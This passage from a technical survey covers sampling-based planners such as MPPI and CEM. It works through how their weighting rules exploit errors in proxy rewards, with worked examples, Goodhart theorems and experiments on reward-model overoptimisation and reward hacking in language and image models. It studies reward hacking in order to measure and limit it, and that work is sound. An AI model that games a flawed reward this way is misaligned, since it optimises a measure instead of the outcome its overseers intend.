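so KL(fit‖p) is at most log(1/ρ). If the cost falls steadily as u rises, for example, the top tenth of a standard Gaussian has mean 1.75 and standard deviation 0.41. The refit then has a divergence of 2.0 nats from the old distribution, against 2.3 for the elites. With a small batch the refit can go further, as in the four-sample REPS example.

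The divergences add up over rounds. If each refit were perfect, two rounds with ρ = 0.1 would select the best 1/100 of the original distribution, and five rounds would select the best 1/100,000, for a total divergence of 11.5 nats.

A Gaussian refit can stop much earlier because its variance shrinks. In the same example, the standard deviation falls to 41% of its previous value in every round. The total movement of the mean is therefore

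1.75 × (1 + 0.41 + 0.41² + …) ≈ 3.0.

With the cost J = −u, the CEM search stops three initial standard deviations from where it began, although the cost keeps falling beyond that point. Keeping the top half of the samples in each round makes it stop sooner, at 2.0 standard deviations. MPPI never stops on the same cost, because its variance is fixed and every exact update moves its mean by σ²/η. CEM implementations often mix the new parameters with the old ones to slow the collapse of the variance.

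### One update with different weights

Wagener and colleagues derive both planners from online learning, the study of algorithms that make a sequence of decisions and incur a loss after each one. Every control step is one decision, and its loss is

−log E[U(J)],

where the utility U falls as the cost rises. Their algorithm lowers this loss with a mirror-descent step, penalised by the KL divergence from the current distribution. For a Gaussian, the new mean is

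μ′ = (1 − γ) μ + γ Σ_i w_i u_i, where w_i = U(J_i)/Σ_j U(J_j).

An exponential utility with γ = 1 gives MPPI. A utility of 1 for costs below a threshold and 0 for costs above it gives the CEM mean update. If both planners updated the same parameters, they would differ only in how they weight samples. In their usual forms, CEM also refits the covariance and MPPI does not, which is why they differ in how far their sampling distributions can move.

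Earlier derivations implicitly fixed the step size γ at 1. Wagener and colleagues found that they could improve existing planners by tuning it, and they ran planners from this family on a real car. They also point out that a low loss only keeps a planner's plans close to optimal for the planning objective. The car still performs badly if the horizon is too short or the model is wrong.

Wang, So and colleagues (2021), in *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence*, connect the two weightings with a continuous family. The Tsallis divergence generalises the KL divergence by replacing log x with (x^(r−1) − 1)/(r − 1), which approaches log x as r approaches 1. Using it as the penalty on movement gives the weights

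w ∝ (1 − J/c)^(1/(r−1)) if J < c, and 0 otherwise,

for non-negative costs and a cut-off c. As r grows, the exponent approaches zero, all samples below the cut-off get equal weight, and the rule becomes CEM's. To reach MPPI, c has to grow as r approaches 1. Setting c = η/(r − 1) makes the weights approach exp(−J/η). If c stays fixed instead, all the weight goes to the best sample.

*Variational Inference MPC for Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Okada and Taniguchi, 2019) fits two more planners into the same scheme. Proportional CEM uses weights that rise linearly from the worst sample to the best. The covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) keeps the best samples and weights them by rank. The table applies several of these rules to the four controls from the MPPI example, with c = 7 for the Tsallis weights.

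| Rule | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | New mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsallis, r = 1.2 | 0% | 0% | 15% | 85% | 1.35 |
| MPPI, η = 2 | 0% | 4% | 26% | 70% | 1.17 |
| Tsallis, r = 2 | 0% | 6% | 39% | 55% | 0.99 |
| Proportional CEM | 0% | 21% | 36% | 43% | 0.71 |
| Tsallis, r = 11 | 0% | 29% | 35% | 36% | 0.57 |
| CEM, ρ = 3/4 | 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.50 |

In the Tsallis paper, Wang and colleagues compared their planner with MPPI and CEM on five simulated systems, from a point moving in a plane to a humanoid, with three kinds of sampling distribution each. The Tsallis weights had the lowest average cost in all 15 settings. MPPI beat CEM in eight of them and lost in seven, doing better with the robot arm and worse with the humanoid.

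Part of the Tsallis planner's advantage may come from tuning. The researchers tuned every method, but theirs had an extra parameter and could approximate either of the others. They had not yet tested it on a physical robot.

### What sets the strength of the search

The number of simulated steps per decision is the number of samples times the horizon times the number of updates. With 1,000 samples, a horizon of 50 and five updates, this is 250,000 steps. At 20 decisions a second, the planner must simulate 5 million steps a second. The samples do not depend on one another, so a graphics processor can simulate them in parallel, but the steps within a trajectory and the successive updates must run in order.

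Drawing more samples makes the batch more likely to contain good plans and reduces the noise in the weighted average. The number required depends on the temperature, the width of the sampler and the shape of the cost, and Honda describes predicting it in advance as an open problem. Lowering the temperature or the elite fraction makes the search greedier but leaves fewer samples to average. With 1,000 samples and ρ = 0.01, CEM has ten elites, which are too few to determine a full covariance matrix for 50 controls, so planners commonly fit a separate distribution for each time step.

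When Wang and colleagues tuned the Tsallis planner, they observed that a smaller elite fraction usually lowered the average cost but made the cost vary more between runs.

A longer horizon lets either planner account for later consequences, but it adds controls to search over and gives model errors more time to build up. It also sharpens MPPI's weights. If every step adds independent variation to the cost, the variance of the total grows in proportion to H. At high temperatures, the KL divergence of the tilt is about Var(J)/(2η²), so going from 25 steps to 100 at the same temperature makes it four times as large, and the user would have to double η to compensate. In CEM, ρ fixes the divergence at any horizon.

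A planner that performs only one update per step can still revise each control many times before applying it. A control enters at the end of the plan and moves forward one place per step, so with a horizon of 50 the planner revises it up to 50 times. The early revisions rely on predictions of a distant state, and new measurements later correct those predictions.

The sampler can matter as much as any of these settings. A narrow sampler needs few samples if it is centred near a good plan, but may never find one if it is centred in the wrong place. Many planners therefore sample smooth sequences, for example by choosing a few points and drawing a curve through them. This reduces the number of dimensions but excludes abrupt movements. Others take their initial plan from a trained policy.

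None of these settings guarantees that a plan obeys a constraint. MPPI and CEM usually assign a large penalty to collisions. As Honda notes, if every sample collides, the resulting plan collides too.

### Replanning compared with training a policy

Policy training optimises over many states in advance, producing parameters that give an action in any state with little computation. A planner optimises while it operates, and only for its current state. It carries only the shifted plan forward to the next decision, so it has to find a good manoeuvre again the next time the same situation arises.

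This also makes a planner easier to redirect. If an engineer adds a penalty for driving near pedestrians, the next plan reflects it, whereas a policy needs more training. A mistake in the cost function takes effect just as quickly, but correcting it removes its influence within a few steps. A policy trained on the wrong reward keeps the resulting behaviour until someone retrains it.

Small updates to a policy accumulate in its parameters throughout training, but a planner that starts each search from the same sampler can move that sampler only as far as one search's updates allow. With a warm start, the sampler's mean can drift much further over many control steps, although MPPI's fixed covariance keeps the spread of the samples constant.

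A policy trained by trial and error receives rewards from the real system or the simulator it trained in. A planner ranks candidate plans only by its model's predictions and executes only the first control of the final plan. Measuring the resulting state corrects the starting point for the next plan but doesn't correct the model. If the model is learned, the planner can favor plans that score well only because of the model's errors.

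### Uses in robotics and in learned world models

Mobile robots are an established application. Honda reports that the navigation software of ROS 2, a widely used open-source robotics system, includes an MPPI planner that runs on an ordinary processor. MPPI suits navigation because its cost function can include an obstacle map directly, even though the cost changes abruptly at the edges of obstacles.

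Legged robots and robot hands have many joints, and accurate equations for their contacts are hard to derive. Planners for these robots use a physics simulator to simulate candidate motions, often thousands in parallel. Some repeat the update while gradually reducing the sampling noise, much as image-generating diffusion models refine a noisy picture. Honda cites two 2025 studies that used this approach on real robots, one four-legged and one humanoid.

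When no simulator is good enough, a system can learn a world model, a neural network trained on experience to predict how the state will change and often the reward too. PETS (probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling) trains several networks on the same data and plans through them with CEM. The networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, which gives the planner a rough measure of uncertainty. According to Okada and Taniguchi, PETS performed competitively with soft actor-critic while needing much less experience of the real system.

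PETS simulates each action sequence several times and averages the returns before applying the elite threshold. The EM derivation would instead apply the threshold to each return and then average the resulting weights. Okada and Taniguchi tried both and found that averaging the returns first worked better, which they attribute to the avoidance of plans with uncertain outcomes. Averaging returns first also reduces the preference for lucky trajectories under exponential weights. They also replaced the single Gaussian with a mixture so that the planner could optimize several plans at once, and this improved on PETS in several simulated locomotion tasks.

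TD-MPC, another system that Honda describes, combines planning with a trained policy. It learns a compact representation of the state, predicts how that representation changes, and plans in it with MPPI. A policy trained alongside the model guides where MPPI samples. Other researchers train a policy to imitate the planner's action distribution, so that the deployed robot can act without planning at every step.

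## How much each weighting rule exploits a wrong reward

Every algorithm described so far computes weights from proxy returns, so none of them distinguishes a good trajectory from one that the proxy overrates. They differ in how much weight an overrated trajectory can get and in whether that weight depends on the size of the overestimate.

### One overrated trajectory out of six

Suppose the current policy produces six trajectories with equal probability, and their proxy returns are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. The first five match the true returns. The sixth trajectory has a true return of 0, and its proxy return is wrong, perhaps because the robot's hand blocked the camera. Before any update, the sixth trajectory has a probability of 0.17 and the average true return is 1.67.

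The table shows one exact update under four rules, first with these returns and then with the wrong return raised from 8 to 80.

| Rule | Weight on the wrong trajectory, proxy 8 | Same, proxy 80 | Average true return, proxy 8 | Same, proxy 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights proportional to return | 0.44 | 0.89 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Exponential weights, η = 4 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.35 | 0.00 |
| KL budget of 0.5 nats | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
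| Best two of six | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Under linear weights, the trajectory with the wrong reward gets 8/18 of the total weight, and 80/90 when that reward is ten times larger. Its share approaches 1 slowly as the error grows.

At a fixed temperature of 4, raising the return by 72 multiplies the weight by exp(18), about 66 million. The other five trajectories together then have less than one ten-millionth of the total weight.

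Under a KL budget, the temperature rises from 2.87 to 37.7, as it did for REPS with one extreme return, so the wrong trajectory's weight hardly changes. The trajectory worth 4 gets four times the weight of the one worth 0 at a temperature of 2.87, but only 11% more weight than it at 37.7.

Selection keeps the same two trajectories in both cases, the one truly worth 4 and the one with the wrong reward. This rule has the highest true return in the table, but that depends on the elite fraction. Keeping only the highest-scoring trajectory would give a true return of 0.

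The rules move different distances in this comparison. When the wrong return is 8, the KL divergence is 0.26 nats for the fixed temperature, 0.39 for linear weights, 0.50 for the budget and 1.10 for selection. A budget of 0.26 nats would give the same weights as the fixed temperature. The important difference is between each rule's two columns.

Linear weights change the average true return by Cov(V, R)/E[R], where V is the true return and R is the proxy return. In this batch the covariance is zero, so the average stays at 1.67. With the wrong return at 80, the covariance is −20 and E[R] is 15, so the average falls by 1.33. An exponential tilt at a high temperature η changes the average by about Cov(V, R)/η. The effect of a small update on the true return therefore depends on whether true and proxy returns rise together under the current policy.

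### How rarity limits the damage

The KL budget and selection both put a ceiling on the weight of an overrated trajectory, and the ceiling depends on how common the trajectory was. Let p be its probability before the update and w its probability afterwards. Grouping all the other trajectories together cannot increase the KL divergence, so a budget of ε implies

w log(w/p) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − p)) ≤ ε.

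With ε = 0.5, the largest possible w is 0.61 if p is 1/6, 0.22 if p is 1/100 and 0.09 if p is 1/10,000. Selection with elite fraction ρ gives w ≤ p/ρ, which is a much tighter limit when errors are rare. For example, keeping the top third can raise a p of 1/100 to at most 0.03. Linear weights and a fixed temperature don't limit w in this way unless the proxy return is bounded.

### Repeating the update

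These ceilings apply to a single update. The next table gives the weight on the wrong trajectory, which has a proxy return of 8, over repeated updates that each start from the distribution the previous one produced.

| Rule | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights proportional to return | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| Exponential weights, η = 4 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| KL budget of 0.5 nats per update | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
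| Best third of the samples | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

After the first selection, half of the new samples are copies of the wrong trajectory, so they fill the top third in the next round. The true return rises from 1.67 to 2 and then drops to 0. The KL budget does hardly better, because after one update a policy that always produces the wrong trajectory is only −log 0.59 ≈ 0.53 nats away, and the second budget of 0.5 nats covers almost all of that. The two rules that best limited a large error in one update are therefore the quickest to concentrate on a moderate error here, partly because their updates are larger.

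With exponential weights, each update multiplies a trajectory's probability by exp(R/η) and then normalises, so K updates at temperature η equal one update of the starting policy at temperature η/K. Two updates at η = 4, for example, give the wrong trajectory a probability of 0.76, the same as one update at η = 2.

*Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this accumulated tilting and uses it to explain reward hacking in text-to-image models. Its derivation shows that if the proxy stays the same and training reaches the exact optimum in every round, all the probability ends up on the outputs with the highest proxy reward, however small the change in each round. Many systems measure each round's KL divergence from a running average of recent models instead of the latest one. The equivalence is then no longer exact, although Zhu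 and colleagues still expect the tilt to accumulate, but more slowly.

At high temperatures, the KL divergence from the starting policy after K tilts is about K² Var(R)/(2η²), so it grows quadratically with the number of updates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) also found that this divergence grew roughly quadratically with the number of steps when language models were trained using PPO with no penalty towards the initial policy. PPO's penalty for moving away from a recent policy slows this growth but doesn't stop it.

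As updates accumulate, the rarity of bad outputs also protects less against a wrong reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues analyse a model that produces bad outputs with a small probability ε, under a proxy reward that rates them γ higher than good ones. Each update multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(γ/η). With γ = η = 1 and one bad output in a thousand, bad outputs become the majority after 7 updates. With one in a million, it takes 14, so making bad outputs a thousand times rarer only doubles the number of updates.

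Checking the proxy on samples from the starting policy would hardly reveal the problem. If the true reward for a bad output is 1 less than for a good one and γ = 1, the proxy reward exceeds the true reward by 2ε on average, or 0.002 when ε is 0.001.

### Staying close to a fixed reference policy

A trust region around the current policy only slows this accumulation, whereas a penalty towards the fixed reference policy p_0 can stop it. To see how the two interact, suppose each update maximises

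E_q[R] − η KL(q‖p_k) − α KL(q‖p_0).

The solution is

q ∝ p_k^{η/(η+α)} p_0^{α/(η+α)} exp(R/(η + α)).

If the current policy is p_0 exp(b_k R), up to normalisation, the next one has the same form with

b_{k+1} = (1 + η b_k)/(η + α).

The values b_k converge to 1/α, so the policy approaches a single tilt of p_0 at temperature α. The per-update temperature η affects only the speed of convergence, because each update multiplies the remaining distance to 1/α by η/(η + α). Without the fixed penalty, α is zero and each update adds 1/η to b_k, so b_k grows without limit.

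In the six-trajectory example with η = α = 4, the weight on the wrong trajectory rises from 0.17 to 0.29, 0.37 and 0.41 over the first three updates, then levels off at 0.46. Without the penalty, it would reach 0.9999 after ten updates.

But a penalty with a fixed α has the same weakness as a fixed temperature. If the wrong return is 80, the limiting policy at α = 4 produces the wrong trajectory almost every time. A hard limit of 0.5 nats on KL(q‖p_0) would hold that trajectory's weight at 0.61 no matter how many updates follow. The designer therefore has to choose both the reference distribution for the divergence and whether to penalise the divergence or cap it.

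Zhu and colleagues use a moving reference and also penalize divergence from the original image model. The penalty is stronger for samples with high proxy rewards, which lets training change poor images freely but limits late gains that may come from flaws in the reward. When the moving reference followed the trained model quickly, divergence from the original model became large and unstable. With text legibility as the reward, the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds.

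*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) explains that a fixed reference also has drawbacks. Because a tilt preserves the relative probabilities of equally rated outputs, an excellent output that the original model rarely produced stays rarer than a common one with the same proxy reward. The penalty can also dominate training as the policy improves and moves away from the reference.

He and colleagues respond by periodically resetting the reference to a recent copy of the policy. This removes the pull toward the old reference but lets the tilts accumulate again. If training converges between resets, m such periods are equivalent to a single tilt of the original model at temperature α/m.

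They also apply the penalty only to the roughly 10% of samples whose proxy reward looks least trustworthy, meaning that the proxy ranks them much higher within the batch than two other reward models do. This check would catch the sixth trajectory if the other two models rated it correctly, but it would miss an error that all three models share.

### Independent Gaussian errors

When outcomes are continuous, the error affects every trajectory a little instead of one trajectory a lot. The proxy return is R = V + X, where V is the true return and X is the error. A weighting rule that uses only R gives the same weight to all trajectories with the same R. It can therefore change how often each value of R occurs, but not the average V among trajectories with that value.

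If V and X are independent and Gaussian with mean zero, that average is kR, where

k = Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

For every rule that uses only the proxy, the true gain is therefore the same fraction k of the proxy gain. This holds for linear weights, exponential weights, a KL budget and selection. The fraction is 0.5 if the true return and the error have equal variances, and 0.8 if the error has half the standard deviation of the true return.

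The rules differ in how far they raise the proxy for a given KL divergence. For a Gaussian proxy, keeping the top 10% of samples raises the mean by about 1.75 standard deviations and has a KL divergence of log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats. An exponential tilt that raises the mean by d standard deviations has a divergence of d²/2, so at 2.30 nats it raises the mean by √4.61 ≈ 2.15 standard deviations. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n outputs and returns the one with the highest proxy score, has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. At the same divergence, it raises the mean more than keeping the top 10% does, but less than the exponential tilt.

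| Rule, at about 2.30 nats | Proxy gain, in standard deviations of R | True gain when k = 0.5, in standard deviations of V | Effective samples out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.24 | 100 |
| Best of 26 | 1.98 | 1.40 | 75 |
| Exponential tilt | 2.15 | 1.52 | 10 |

The tilt gains the most proxy return per nat, as in the comparison with CEM, but leaves the fewest effective samples. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, found that best-of-n comes much closer to the tilt if n varies at random. When n is one plus a Poisson-distributed number, and proxy scores are rescaled to a uniform distribution, best-of-n needs at most 0.007 nats more than the tilt to reach the same expected score.

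The true gain has a ceiling as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that if true returns are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the reference can raise the average true return by more than σ√(2K). The proof uses the fact that an exponential tilt maximises the penalised objective. For every η > 0,

E_q[V] ≤ η KL(q‖p) + η log E_p[exp(V/η)] ≤ ηK + σ²/(2η),

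and the right-hand side is smallest at η = σ/√(2K). At 2.30 nats the ceiling is 2.15σ, which a tilt on the true return would reach. The tilt on the flawed proxy reaches 1.52σ, or 71% of it. In general this share is √k, the correlation between proxy and true return.

Aouad and colleagues derive a second ceiling from the data used to train the proxy. A dataset of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the data cover at most 2pM relevant ones on average, and the true gain cannot exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.001, moving more than about 5.3 nats from the reference cannot raise this ceiling. Their model treats the true rewards of different responses as independent, so it leaves out anything a reward model learns about unseen responses from similar ones.

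At a fixed temperature η, an error X that is independent of the true return V multiplies the average weight at every value of V by the same factor. As long as E[exp(X/η)] is finite, the error therefore increases the KL divergence without reducing the true return. Under a KL budget, the error uses up part of the budget. When V and X are Gaussian with equal variances, the temperature has to rise by a factor of √2 to stay within the budget, which cuts the gain in true return to 71% of what it would be without the error.

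In the Gaussian case, true return cannot fall as proxy return rises if the error is independent. Gao and colleagues point out that this model cannot fully explain their own measurements, in which the true score eventually fell.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If a is the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance, the fraction becomes

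(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

They derive this fraction for the case where selection becomes stricter and stricter, and assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the fraction positive. For Gaussians, the same fraction applies to any rule that uses only the proxy. The fraction can be negative if the error varies more than the true return and tends to be large where the true return is low. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, so each unit of proxy gain lowers the true return by a quarter of a unit, starting with the first update.

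Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that the correlation between proxy and true return among the selected samples falls towards zero even when the true return keeps rising. Strict selection leaves samples with almost identical proxy returns, so the remaining differences in proxy return explain little of the variation in true return. A weak correlation late in training therefore does not by itself show that further optimisation does harm.

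### A rare, large error

The next example keeps the error independent but makes it rare and large. Let the true return be a standard Gaussian, and let the proxy overrate one trajectory in a thousand by 100. Selection then has the following effect:

| Share of samples kept | Overrated share of those kept | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| 1% | 10% | 2.43 |
| 0.2% | 50% | 1.68 |
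| 0.1% | 100% | 0.00 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 1.75 |

As selection becomes stricter, the true return rises until overrated trajectories displace the best accurately scored ones. Once only overrated trajectories remain, stricter selection picks the best among them, and the true return rises again.

This example conflicts with a theorem in the paper by Khalaf and colleagues. As stated, the theorem implies that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation gets stronger, under both best-of-n and exponential tilts. In the example, the average true return under best-of-n has two turning points, with values of about 2.3 at n = 100, 0.9 at n = 2,500 and 2.5 at n = 100,000. Cutting off the Gaussian's extreme values and adding a constant would make the true return bounded and non-negative without changing this. The theorem's conclusion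 does hold if the average true return, plotted against the proxy return, rises to a single peak and then falls. This extra assumption may often be realistic.

At equal KL divergence, selection now does far better than the exponential tilt. At 2 nats, selection keeps the top 13.5% of trajectories and raises the average true return to 1.60. Nearly all of the tilt's divergence comes from the overrated trajectories, whose probability it raises from 0.001 to 0.39 at a temperature of 15.5. The average true return rises by only 0.06, whereas with a perfect proxy it would have risen by 2. The tilt produces the largest proxy gain per nat, which makes it the best rule for Gaussian errors but the worst here.

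### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy upper tail if its probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential, meaning that exp(tx) P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy return has a heavy upper tail and a finite mean under the reference policy, limiting KL divergence from that policy does not limit the expected proxy return. For any target return and any positive KL limit, some distribution has an expected proxy return above the target and a KL divergence below the limit.

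The proof constructs such a distribution. It picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability of returns above t to c/t, for a constant c, while leaving relative probabilities unchanged on each side of the threshold. The mean rises by at least about c, since a probability of c/t now falls on returns larger than t. The KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) log(1/P(R > t)).

For a heavy tail the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

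Take a proxy return that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for x ≥ 1, and let c = 10.

| Threshold t | Probability above t, before | After | KL divergence | Rise in mean proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 | 0.15 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 | 0.020 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 15 |

For a Gaussian with the same standard deviation, raising the mean by 15 would take 150 nats.

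A second theorem shows that if the true return is light-tailed under the reference policy, a policy's mean true return approaches the reference policy's as the KL divergence between them approaches zero. Together, the two theorems imply that some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy return and no more true return than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. The result extends from distributions to policies when actions have deterministic effects and the return depends only on the final state. A language model that receives one score for its finished text meets both conditions. These results do not require the error to be independent of the true return.

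The theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training will find them. Weighted-sample algorithms can only reweight what the policy has already produced, and very high returns are rare. In the example, the highest return in 1,000 samples is typically around 10, and a return above 1,000 occurs once in a billion samples. A weighting rule would therefore have to move the policy towards higher returns over many rounds. A search that uses gradients of the proxy might find such policies sooner.

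The theory behind exponential weights fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because E[exp(R/η)] is then infinite at every temperature η. The exponential tilt therefore does not exist, and the penalised objective has no maximum. In a finite batch at a fixed temperature, the weights depend mainly on the most extreme sample. Kwa and colleagues argue informally, without proof, that a policy trained under a KL limit would probably end up with almost no true gain, because making rare exploits more extreme would raise the reward more than improving ordinary outputs would.

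Selection does not avoid the problem if it becomes strict enough. Kwa and colleagues prove that the average true return among trajectories with proxy returns above t falls back to its starting value as t grows, under three conditions:

- The true return V has a finite mean and is independent of the error X.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them is almost always responsible.
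- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Formally, tᵖ P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

Suppose instead that the error's tail falls faster than any exponential, the error is independent of V, and V has no upper limit. Then the average true return grows without bound as selection gets stricter, as in the Gaussian case.

This second result depends on the error being independent of the true return. In a counterexample from the same paper, the true return is a standard Gaussian, and the error is Gaussian with variance 4 when the true return lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every value of the true return and all tails are light, but strict selection picks almost only trajectories with nonzero error, whose true return cannot exceed 1. The paper gives the limit of the average true return as 0, but it should be 1, because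 among those trajectories the ones with a higher true return need a smaller error to pass the threshold. With either limit, the average true return stops growing as selection becomes stricter.

If large errors tend to occur with low true returns, strict selection can also lower the average true return below its starting value. In the simplest version of an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the true return g has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error exceeds x with probability exp(−g(x − 1)) for x ≥ 1. Very large errors then occur mostly when g is close to zero. Keeping only trajectories with a proxy return above 100 lowers the average true return from 1 to about 0.01.

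The heavy-tailed theorem doesn't apply if the proxy return is bounded, although a large bounded error can do similar damage, as the overrating by 100 did. Bounding can also introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program whose real profits are heavy-tailed. If the designer clips its reward, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same reward. The reward models they examined looked light-tailed, so the theorem may be less relevant to typical language-model training than to other reward sources.

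### What the refit adds or removes

These calculations assume the policy can match the weighted distribution exactly. A restricted policy class cannot always single out the overrated trajectory, which may help or hurt.

Suppose the policy in the six-trajectory example can choose only among three pairs, with both members of a pair equally likely. The M-step gives each pair the combined weight of its members. If the wrong trajectory is paired with the one truly worth 4, an update at η = 4 gives the wrong trajectory a probability of 0.31, compared with 0.46 under an unrestricted policy. The average true return rises from 1.67 to 1.90, whereas under an unrestricted policy it falls to 1.35. Further updates raise the restricted policy's average true return towards 2, and the wrong trajectory's probability never exceeds 0.5.

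If the wrong trajectory is instead paired with the one worth 0, and the other pairs are 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the same update lowers the true return to 1.32. Further updates lower it to 0, because the policy moves entirely to the pair with no true value. The wrong trajectory's own weight is only 0.26 after the first update, lower than in the other pairing. That weight alone is a poor measure of the damage, because the refit also raises the probability of any trajectory the policy class cannot separate from the wrong one.

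A Gaussian refit can miss a narrow error. Suppose the five honest trajectories use control settings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in order of return, and the wrong one uses a setting of 10. At η = 4, the refitted Gaussian has mean 5.9 and standard deviation 3.9. Only about 6% of its samples fall within half a unit of the wrong setting, although that setting had 46% of the weight. But the refitted policy now often tries settings between 4 and 10, where the batch had no samples and the proxy may have other errors. If the proxy overrates the whole region around 10, the averaging gives little protection.

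The refit can also change the policy without increasing its reward. Gao and colleagues note that some changes to a policy raise its KL divergence from the reference without affecting either the proxy or the true score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour greatly. They therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different algorithms optimise. The equal-KL comparisons above hold for exact weighted distributions, and a fitted policy may gain less reward for the same divergence.

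Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same reward model for both. The true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true scores was nearly the same. Although a larger network can represent the weighted distribution more closely, this suggests that the smaller policy's capacity was not what limited how much it exploited the proxy. The evidence is limited because they compared only two sizes.

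## What experiments show about exploiting reward and model errors

To find out whether an algorithm has exploited its proxy reward, researchers must also measure the true reward. When the true reward is a person's judgement, scoring enough outputs is too expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a large reward model, whose score they called the gold reward. They trained a proxy reward model to predict which of two outputs the gold model preferred, then optimised a language model against the proxy and tracked both scores.

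One method was best-of-n sampling, which is the selection step of CEM with a single elite and no refit. Its KL divergence from the original model grows slowly, from 1.4 nats at n = 10 to 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

The gold reward at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then peaked and fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Many later experiments copy this design. Its main weakness is that the gold reward comes from another neural network, so the gap between proxy and gold may differ from the gap between a reward model and human judgments.

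### Best-of-n and exponential tilting on the same answers

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers from a small language model. They then drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and scored every answer with both the proxy and the gold model. They used these same answers to test best-of-n with n up to 8,192 and exponential tilting at a range of temperatures.

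For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold reward each method reached. Their theory predicts that this peak grows with the number of comparisons M as a + b√(log M). The table shows how much of the variation in the peaks this formula explains (R²). In the rows with noisy labels, random errors reversed about a third of the comparisons.

| Proxy size | Labels | R², best-of-n | R², tilting |
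|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

More data therefore raises the peak, but slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 4,800 adds 0.38b, going from there to 38,400 adds 0.34b, and going from there to 300,000 adds 0.30b. The exact form of the curve is less certain, because for the smallest proxy a formula with log M instead of √(log M) fits about as well, and slightly better with noisy labels.

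The similar R² values show that the peaks of both methods follow the same kind of curve, but not that the peaks are equally high or that the gold reward falls equally fast beyond them. The design also makes both methods start and end at the same gold reward, so they can differ only in between. At n = 8,192 and at a temperature near zero, both return the highest-scoring answer in the pool.

The pool also leaves out very rare errors. If the proxy badly overrates one answer in a million, fewer than 1% of these pools would contain such an answer. Selection did far better than tilting at equal KL divergence in the earlier calculation with a rare, large error.

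### Stopping at the peak

If the gold reward peaks, the simplest remedy is to stop optimizing at the peak. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging, and they study it for best-of-n and for a softer version that draws n answers and returns one at random, with probability proportional to exp(R/η). MPPI weights its sampled plans in the same way but averages them. As the temperature η approaches zero, the softer version becomes best-of-n, and when η is very high, it returns an ordinary sample from the model.

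The HedgeTune algorithm needs a set of answers with both proxy and true scores. It first replaces each proxy score with its percentile rank. For the soft version, it then looks for the temperature η at which the covariance between true reward and rank, measured over the returned answers, is zero. This covariance equals the derivative of the average true reward with respect to 1/η, so while it is positive, lowering the temperature further raises the average true reward.

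The six trajectories from the earlier example show what this gains. Their proxy returns were 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and the last one was truly worth 0. Suppose each step up in rank multiplies a trajectory's weight by a fixed factor:

| Factor per rank | Average true return |
|---|---|
| 1 (no tilt) | 1.67 |
| 1.3 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1.17 |

The covariance is zero at a factor of about 1.3. The true return gains only 0.11 at that point because the worthless trajectory ranks highest, so any tilt upweights it most.

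Khalaf and colleagues tested hedging on 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. When only the top 5% of answers were affected, the best temperature gave about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n once n reached roughly 50. At n = 50, the highest-scoring answer falls in the affected 5% 92% of the time, compared with 40% at n = 10.

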